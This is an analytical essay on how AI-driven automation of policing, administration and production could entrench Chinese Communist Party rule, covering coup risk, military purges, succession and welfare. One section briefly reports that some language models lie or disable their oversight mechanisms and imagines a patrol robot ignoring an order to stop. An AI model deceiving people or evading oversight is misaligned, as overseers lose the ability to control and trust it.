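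China's leaders keep several competing security agencies, and party committees supervise them at every level of government. This makes it harder for a police chief to turn on the leadership, but it takes a lot of people.

Automated police seem to offer a leader a way to put down protests without making any general indispensable. He would need the support of fewer officers and officials, so his winning coalition would shrink. Those who remained in it would find it harder to bargain with him.

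Victor Shih has studied how Mao Zedong gained this kind of freedom without machines, through a method Shih calls a "coalition of the weak". Shih told Marquis in *Victor Shih on ‘coalitions of the weak’ and how China is ruled* that Mao first governed with other veterans of the revolution, who had their own followers and considered themselves his equals. After Mao's economic campaign of 1958 to 1962 caused a famine that killed tens of millions, some of these veterans criticized him.

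During the Cultural Revolution, Mao purged many of these veterans and promoted people who could not replace him. Some of those he promoted had belonged to an army that split from the main party in the 1930s, and were still marked as disloyal for it. Others were junior propaganda writers with no following. Later he gave senior posts to ordinary workers and farmers.

They could hold these posts because the party and army had become so well organized that a division would move even if an inexperienced official gave the order. In a less organized regime, a ruler needs capable lieutenants to get anything done, even though they are dangerous to him.

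AI could take this further. If software reliably turned a leader's instructions into budgets, patrols and arrests, he could fill nearly every post with weak people. Shih thinks it is too early to say whether Xi will govern this way. In 2022 Xi mostly promoted well-connected officials who had worked with him for years. Shih expects that any shift to weaker people would begin to show at the 2027 party congress or the one after it.

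### The people with the passwords

Automation would also create new insiders, because somebody has to train the models, approve their updates, run the data centers and keep the electricity on. The party already has ways to control AI companies, but it would come to depend on its own representatives there.

A general who wants to remove Xi has to recruit other officers, any of whom might report him. If each has a 10 percent chance of doing so, a plot that needs 20 people has about a 12 percent chance of staying secret. If machines obeyed whoever controlled their software, an engineer with no troops might need a plot of only three people, which would have a 73 percent chance of staying secret.

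The ruling group could therefore become smaller while each member became more dangerous to the leader. A careful leader might build several AI systems to monitor one another, or require a dozen officials to approve any important change. Both measures would make a coup harder, but he would again need the support of some of the people he had hoped to do without.

### The army purges

Xi's treatment of his generals shows how deeply a leader can distrust insiders when the public has no organized way to challenge the party. Pei thinks that "only regime insiders pose a plausible threat" to Xi's rule today.

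*The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom the party has officially purged since 2022. Another 65 have missed meetings they should have attended, which often means an investigation is under way. At least 46 of them went missing in 2025. The party has purged, or may have purged, 41 of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or reached that rank later. Xi approved many of these promotions himself.

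In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the army's top general, who had long seemed to be Xi's closest military ally, and Liu Zhenli, the head of the joint staff. Their removal in August left two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that once had seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party expelled both men in September, accusing them of corruption, disloyalty and having "formed cliques and factions", according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026).

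Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the commission, made his career in discipline and personnel work. The party promoted him to the Politburo in October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

The experts in the CSIS collection disagree about why Xi purged senior officers. Thomas Christensen calls the corruption charge against Zhang Youxia a "red herring", because bribery pervades the army. He thinks Xi saw Zhang as a political threat, or took slow progress on military goals as a sign of disloyalty. Taylor Fravel points out that the purges have affected about 52 percent of senior positions, which suggests to him that Xi was also unhappy with the army's performance.

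Culver thinks Xi purges generals because he wants an army that would obey if the events of 1989 happened again. If so, Xi is sacrificing a lot for obedience that machines might one day provide, and he might purge fewer generals once he no longer needed them to control crowds. But he would still need them to fight a war, and they would still have weapons.

The purges are hard to reconcile with the idea that a leader relaxes once the public can't remove him. They fit better with the earlier finding that leaders narrow their coalitions when insiders are the greater threat. A weak leader could hardly have removed so many generals, so the purges don't show that Xi is weak.

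### AI that the party can't control

The party has similar worries about AI itself. Shih told Patel about a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee who oversees technology. As Shih recalled it, Ding said China should invest in AI but not go all out before it knows where the brakes are.

Shih thinks leaders fear that someone, possibly a party member, will use AI to take power from the party. He expects them to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI and give those people the authority to stop it. He also thinks leaders will want people to check what AI systems publish, however well the systems seem to behave.

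Weber also warns that the machines might fail to follow orders even if nobody has taken control of them. Some language models already lie or disable their oversight mechanisms. A patrol robot that learned to chase people well might ignore an officer's order to stop. The same fault could spread through the software that runs a whole city. Even systems that behaved well could become so complicated that the police trusted them without understanding them.

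In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, goes further and argues that even the strictest authoritarian government won't be able to hold autonomous AI to account. His argument is mainly about law. The party could cut the power to a data center without a legal theory, but it would be reluctant to do so if hospitals and police stations depended on it.

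Weber thinks the party must choose between leaving decisions to people, who will sometimes make disastrous mistakes, and leaving them to machines, which it may lose control of in a way it doesn't understand. As long as leaders fear the machines more, they will keep people in a position to stop them, and those people could refuse an order to fire on a crowd. They would be a much weaker check than a conscript army, because the party would choose them for their loyalty and their job would be to protect it from the machines.

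### How long could it last?

The Soviet Union lasted 74 years by Weber's count, and the People's Republic of China is now 77 years old. Weber cites research showing that regimes that rely on digital repression last longer, but those that can afford it may have been stronger to begin with.

Small differences in a dictatorship's yearly risk of falling greatly change its chance of lasting a century. About 4.6 percent of the dictatorships that Wright and colleagues studied fell in an average year. At that rate, one in a hundred would survive a century. If automation cut the risk to 1 percent a year, 37 in a hundred would survive, and at 0.1 percent, 90 would. Nobody knows China's current risk, but it is probably below the average for dictatorships. How automation could change it depends on which dangers would remain.

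Popular revolt would become much less likely to succeed. Weber doubts this because he thinks people will always surprise the authorities. His example is students in Zhengzhou who began cycling 65 kilometers through the night to eat dumplings in Kaifeng. Officials watched the craze grow for weeks before tens of thousands of students blocked the highway in November 2024. The officials misjudged that crowd, but a crowd that surprised automated police might still have no way to defeat them.

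Public anger over economic failure would also be less dangerous to the party, because AI income could still pay for surveillance when unemployment rose. Even the famine under Mao did not bring down the party, and the challenge to him came from other leaders. A ruler surrounded by people too weak to challenge him could continue a disastrous policy for longer.

Automation would not end splits among the leaders, but it might change how they are resolved. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Had the troops been automated, the outcome would have depended on who controlled them. Such a struggle might end within hours, and the faction that wanted to shoot might win.

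A leader who replaces people with machines will still die and need a successor. Xi is 73 and will probably begin a fourth term as party leader in 2027. Shih said in 2025 that there was no succession plan. Naming an heir is dangerous for both the leader and the heir, because the heir needs his own supporters and the leader sees them as a threat. Mao's chosen successor, Lin Biao, would not purge a close follower when Mao wanted him to. Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country.

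When Mao died, the surviving veterans had known one another for decades and settled the succession with fairly little violence. Shih expects the next succession to be more brutal. Today's Politburo members come from separate parts of the bureaucracy and have little reason to trust one another, and he thinks Xi probably arranged it that way.

Automation could help with some of the disorder. Shih gives the example of an official who approves large transfers of money out of China. Today he refuses bribes because someone in Beijing would notice. If Xi died and nobody seemed to be in charge, he might accept $100 million, and enough such transfers could cause a financial crisis. Software would keep blocking them. But someone would need the power to change its instructions, and the factions would fight over that power.

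Succession alone could limit how long the regime lasts. Even if it faced no other danger, a regime that changed leaders every 15 years, with a 10 percent risk of ending at each change, would have about a 50 percent chance of surviving a century.

The regime could also survive without the party really ruling. The party has so many members, and cells in nearly every workplace, because its leaders have needed people to organize other people. A leader whose machines did that work might see the party as one more group of insiders who could turn on him. Shih notes that Xi's daughter has become more visible, though he thinks prejudice against women would keep her from leading the party. But she would not need to lead the party if controlling the machines were enough to rule China.

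## Whether the party would share the wealth

Whoever controlled the machines would also control most of what other people had to live on. China's leaders promise that everyone will benefit from AI, but Xi Jinping has warned for years against giving people too much. The hardening argument depends largely on what people would receive. This also matters to the security argument, because being safe from arrest helps people less if they can't pay the rent.

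### Reasons to expect sharing

Under China's constitution, the state-owned economy belongs to the whole people, so the party could share a good deal of AI income without confiscating anything. Companies with at least some state ownership produce 30 to 40 percent of GDP, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*. By the end of 2020, the government had given the social security system shares worth 1.68 trillion yuan in 93 central firms and financial institutions.

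The party also has a record of sharing growth, though in small amounts. When revenue boomed in the 2000s, Hu Jintao's government abolished the tax on farming and set up health insurance and pensions for rural people. In August 2021 Xi made "common prosperity" a central aim, by which he meant a larger middle class, better public services, limits on excessive incomes and more donations from the rich. Donations soon followed, including pledges of 100 billion yuan each from Tencent and Alibaba. Plans to tax wealth stalled. The legislature approved a property tax trial that October, but the finance ministry put it off the following March as the housing market slumped.

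Fear of unrest may give the party a stronger reason to share the wealth than socialism does. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, describes a tacit bargain in which citizens accept one-party rule in exchange for rising living standards, and mass unemployment would break that bargain.

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, argues in The Korea Times that better welfare would help China automate faster, because people resist machines less if losing a job doesn't leave them destitute. He cites research on England during the Industrial Revolution, when counties that spent more per person on poor relief had fewer riots. South Korea and Taiwan could suppress unions, he says, partly because they offered workers factory jobs and a richer future. China's displaced office workers have no such prospect. This gives the party a good reason to share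 the wealth while workers can still obstruct automation, but not to keep paying them once the machines are in place.

### What Xi has against welfare

Xi attacked generous welfare in the same speech that launched the common prosperity campaign. Matt Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* quotes Xi as saying that China must "steer clear of the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". Xi added that the warning would still apply when China was more developed and the state had more money.

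In December 2021, Xi told the country's top economic policymakers that some countries had "embraced populism and pampered" large numbers of people, according to Bloomberg's *Xi's AI Nightmare Is an Out-of-Control Welfare State* (2026). He was referring to Latin America, where he thought high welfare had left people idle and budgets overstretched.

Xi had acted on this view during the pandemic. The United States sent most adults up to $3,200 in three rounds of payments. Beijing mostly gave tax relief to companies, while some cities handed out shopping vouchers. Bloomberg reports that Xi feared cash payments would set a precedent that could backfire on the party and on him.

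Xi therefore objects to the cost of welfare, to the idleness he thinks it causes and to the expectations it creates. AI wealth that needs no workers would remove the objection about cost. If AI doubled China's GDP and the state collected a quarter of the increase, it would gain about 35 trillion yuan a year, or nearly 25,000 yuan per person. Average disposable income was about 43,000 yuan in 2025. Idleness would also matter less if the economy didn't need most people's work. But the worry about expectations might grow, since people who knew the state could afford more would have reason to ask for it.

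Xi accepts some cash payments. In 2025 the government introduced a benefit of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, whatever the parents earn. It budgeted about 90 billion yuan for the first year, or 0.06 percent of GDP. The government wanted to raise the birth rate, so the benefit also fits the idea that the state pays for people it expects to need.

### What households get now

Frey writes that public social spending in China is around 10 percent of GDP, less than half the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Doubling it would cost about 14 trillion yuan a year, more than a third of the state's current revenue.

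The money also goes disproportionately to people who already have good jobs. In 2025 the minimum state pension for rural people and others outside the employees' scheme was 143 yuan a month, while retired urban employees typically got more than 3,000. The household registration system ties many benefits to where a family is registered, which disadvantages hundreds of millions of migrants. Selena Guo, a researcher at the advisory firm China Policy, told ChinaTalk that little about the system is redistributive.

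Unemployment insurance would be the obvious way to help people who lost their jobs to AI, but few unemployed people receive it. At the end of 2023, about 3.5 million people were drawing it, or about one in seven of the roughly 25 million unemployed in China's cities.

China's GDP per person has grown about tenfold in yuan since 2002, and the party has spent more of that growth on infrastructure and industry than on household benefits. A much richer party might be more generous, but it would still have to change its spending priorities to share AI income widely.

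### What China has done about AI and jobs

Chinese officials and experts have only recently begun to worry much about AI and employment. Early in 2024 Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, asked about a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank the risks that concerned them most over the coming decade. AI's effect on jobs came sixth of seven. When he repeated the exercise early in 2026, it came second, just behind misinformation and far ahead of the rest.

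He calls these surveys "very unscientific", and the participants may not have said what they really thought. But official language changed in the same direction. In September 2025 an official framework on AI safety warned that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished". The hardening argument starts from a similar premise, although the framework treats it as an economic risk rather than a political one.

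Several people in Chinese AI policy separately told Sheehan that events in Wuhan had changed officials' minds. In June 2024, as Baidu's robotaxis spread through the city, a taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The letter became a leading topic on social media. According to Scanlon, the authorities then stopped approving new vehicles and new cities for Baidu for several months. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralyzed the service by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and canceling, but he could find no record of it.

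In August 2025 China's cabinet included jobs in its "AI+" plan, which mainly aims to spread AI through the whole economy. One clause in the English translation of the plan by the State Council (2025) calls for using AI to assess employment risks and for steering innovation toward areas that create jobs. Sheehan translates the same words as a call to assess the employment risks of AI itself. His reading now looks right, because the cabinet ordered officials in its October 2026 guidelines to assess AI's effect on jobs.

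Those guidelines appeared on October 23, nearly nine months after the labor ministry said in January 2026 that it was drafting a document on AI and employment, according to Li (2026) in *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*. Between the two, a five-year employment plan gave priority to stable employment in labor-intensive industries, as Huang reported in *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*.

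The full text, in Yicai's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026), contains no new cash benefit. It tells officials to pay existing unemployment insurance promptly to those who qualify. It encourages companies to "explore" an unemployment buffer period, in which they would warn workers in advance and help them move to other jobs. The part on income distribution mostly concerns how companies should pay AI specialists and skilled workers, although it sounds like a plan to share AI profits. The firmest rule requires officials to assess job risks when they review certain AI projects that could put many people out of work.

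Others have proposed more. Liu Qingfeng, the founder of the AI company iFlytek and a deputy in the national legislature, called in 2025 for an unemployment insurance program, with its own fund, for people who lose work to AI. In February 2026 Cai Fang, probably China's best-known labor economist, argued that the government should spend more on welfare, consider a universal basic income, and subsidize work such as the performing arts. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told reporters that a share of what robots produce could go straight to the state. His idea would raise revenue without giving citizens any claim to it. The October guidelines adopted none of these proposals.

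### Rulings against replacing workers

Chinese law gave some employees more protection than the guidelines did. An employer can normally dismiss someone if the "objective circumstances" behind the contract have changed so much that neither side can carry it out. In a case that Beijing's labor bureau publicized in December 2025, an arbitration panel decided that AI's ability to do a job does not count as such a change. The company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not pass the risk on to its employee.

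A court in Hangzhou took the same view in April 2026. A financial technology company had told a quality-assurance worker that AI could take over his job, and offered him another at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000. It fired him when he refused. He won in arbitration and then in two courts, and the company had to pay him more than 260,000 yuan, according to ChinaTalk.

That is a little over ten months of his old salary. A company that expected software to do the work for years might gladly pay it, so rulings like this may make dismissal more expensive without preventing it. They also don't help people who are never hired, because a company that uses AI instead of taking on trainees doesn't have to dismiss anyone. Youth unemployment was 16.9 percent in March 2026.

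The rulings depend on the party's support, too. Chinese courts do not set binding precedents as American courts do. Officials pick "representative cases" and promote them through state media when they want other courts and companies to notice. They can also make rulings harder to find. In three months of 2021, more than 11 million cases disappeared from the national database of judgments. If the party decided that companies should automate faster, it could promote different cases without changing the law.

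### Does the party need workers or fear them?

Some of these measures make sense for a party that needs workers. Training keeps people productive, and sending AI first to sectors short of labor raises output. Jobs also support the budget, since social insurance contributions alone supply about a quarter of state revenue.

Slowing the spread of AI in labor-intensive industries is harder to explain this way, because it gives up output that machines could have produced. Fear of unrest explains it better. The State Council placed AI job losses under its procedures for preventing mass unemployment and told agencies to respond jointly to labor disputes involving AI. An industry representative told Scanlon that the delivery company Meituan had limited its use of autonomous vehicles because officials wanted to protect its millions of couriers, who live in cities and already message one another.

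Officials have also tried to calm people without giving them anything. The state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* argued that "technological anxiety," like AI, must be controllable, and told online platforms to stop warning that people who don't use AI will fall behind.

An experiment by the political scientists Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu supports the same explanation. They posted requests for help with welfare payments on the websites of 2,103 Chinese county governments, and about a third replied. When the request mentioned that people might take collective action, the response rate was 8 to 10 percentage points higher. Claiming to be a loyal party member made no clear difference.

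The workers whom AI now threatens most are also well placed to cause trouble. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72 percent of Chinese workers do jobs that require physical presence, which today's AI threatens less. Many of the other 200 million or so are young, educated city dwellers, as were many of the protesters in 1989 and 2022.

The party probably shares wealth both because it needs workers and because it fears unrest, but the fear could outlast the need. In that case, automated policing would endanger people's incomes more than automated factories would, because it would weaken the party's remaining reason to share.

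### Welfare as a way to watch people

Fear can also influence who gets benefits and what officials expect in return. China's minimum income program, *dibao*, tops up the incomes of very poor households. It began in Shanghai in 1993 and later spread nationwide, and about 40 million people were receiving it at the end of 2024.

In her 2020 book *Welfare for Autocrats*, Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, uses interviews, neighborhood surveys, government records and online experiments to show how local officials turned this program into a means of control. From around 2000, the leadership increasingly pressed local officials to prevent unrest. In cities, the neighborhood committees that help decide who gets *dibao* also keep watch on people the authorities consider threats, such as released prisoners and persistent petitioners. Pan found that these people got priority for the payments.

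*Dibao* suits this purpose because eligibility depends on a family's circumstances. Applicants must report what everyone in the household earns and owns, and officials visit regularly to check whether the family still qualifies. During these visits, officials can also find out whether a petitioner is planning another trip to Beijing. The petitioner has a reason to stay home because he could lose the income. Pan calls this "repressive assistance". Anyone who looked only at arrests and welfare spending could mistake it for generosity.

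But Pan found that the practice damaged people's opinion of the government, and that poor people who were refused help sometimes protested. They could see the money going to people the state considered troublemakers.

AI income could remove that problem by letting the party pay everyone. Officials would then have no need to check who was poor, so they would also lose their excuse for visits. That is an advantage over *dibao*, though it would protect people less if AI systems already watched them, and the party could still stop the payments.

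### Who could take the income away

People could have the same income under very different arrangements. The table compares three by who could take that income from one person.

| Arrangement | Who could stop it | What might hold them back |
|---|---|---|
| A protected job | The employer, or officials who stop enforcing the protection | The cost of compensation, and any need for the person's work |
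| A payment at the party's discretion | An official with access to the payment system | Fear of how people would react |
| Shares or a legal entitlement | On paper, nobody without legal grounds | Courts, if they can rule against the party |

**Protected jobs.** A worker whose employer needs her can bargain by threatening to leave. If a machine could do her job and only a rule keeps her there, she may have the same salary but no bargaining power. Chinese workers also have little power to defend such a rule. The only legal unions belong to a federation that the party controls, and when workers in Shenzhen tried to organize independently in 2018, the authorities jailed people involved. Unlike payments, protected jobs would still give people a daily routine and colleagues with whom they could organize.

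**Payments at the party's discretion** are the easiest to use against individuals. In June 2022 customers of several rural banks in Henan planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, because they could not withdraw their savings. Officials turned 1,317 of the customers' health codes red, though the codes were meant for controlling Covid. The red codes kept them off trains and out of public buildings. After a public outcry, the city punished five officials, so there was still some limit on what officials could do. A payment system that reached every phone would give officials a similar tool, and stopping one person's money would attract less attention than stopping over a thousand people from traveling.

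**Shares or legal entitlements** offer the most protection where courts are independent, but even there the protection is incomplete. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the dividend money, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the cut, but Alaskans could sue over it, and could campaign and vote against the politicians responsible.

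Chinese citizens already formally own the state's companies, but they cannot sell their stake, vote on how managers run the companies or demand a dividend. Villagers collectively own rural land and could in theory share the rent from a data center built on it, but ChinaTalk reports that village heads often make deals without the villagers' meaningful agreement.

Shares in people's own names would be better than this, because owners could sell them and everyone would know what a share should pay. But the party controls the courts, so they would be unlikely to stop it from freezing a dissident's shares. Legal ownership would protect people mainly by making any cut to everyone's payments obvious.

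### Comfort on the party's terms

A party that shared its wealth out of fear would have good reason to keep the power to stop paying. In an invented example based on the revolt constraint, a revolt has a 50 percent chance of success. A citizen would gain 20 if it succeeded, but would lose 7 by taking part, whether or not it succeeded. Her expected gain of 10 is more than the 7 she would lose, so she joins.

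Now suppose the party gives her an income worth 5 that nobody can take away. If a new government would leave her no better off than in the first case, she would gain only 15 from a successful revolt. Her expected gain is 7.5, which is still more than her expected cost of 7, so she joins. If the party would instead stop paying anyone who took part in a failed revolt, she would also have a 50 percent chance of losing the 5. That raises her expected cost from 7 to 9.5, so she stays home. The income is the same in both cases, but the party is safer when it can stop paying it.

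The effect would be stronger if people had no other income. Someone who loses a job today can look for another employer, and her family may be able to support her in the meantime. If the state provided nearly all household income, someone whose payments were cut off could not replace that income elsewhere, and relatives who helped her might risk losing their own payments.

Party rule would have hardened even if such a society were as comfortable as the one in Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario, because anyone who objected could lose her income. Kuwait's emirs suspended the elected assembly even though the state provided free schooling and health care. Abundance might leave people content with this arrangement, but their contentment would not give them a way to resist if the party changed the terms.

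Taking money from everyone at once is more dangerous for a ruler than taking it from one person, because it gives everyone the same grievance. Chinese leaders discussed raising the retirement age for more than a decade before doing so in 2024, and they spread the change over 15 years. In February 2023, after Wuhan cut the monthly payments into retirees' medical accounts, thousands of elderly people gathered in the streets. The reform went ahead, but officials had to explain it and face the crowds. A universal payment would give citizens some protection against a general cut, as long as crowds still worried the party, but a person who lost her payment alone would have no crowd to join.
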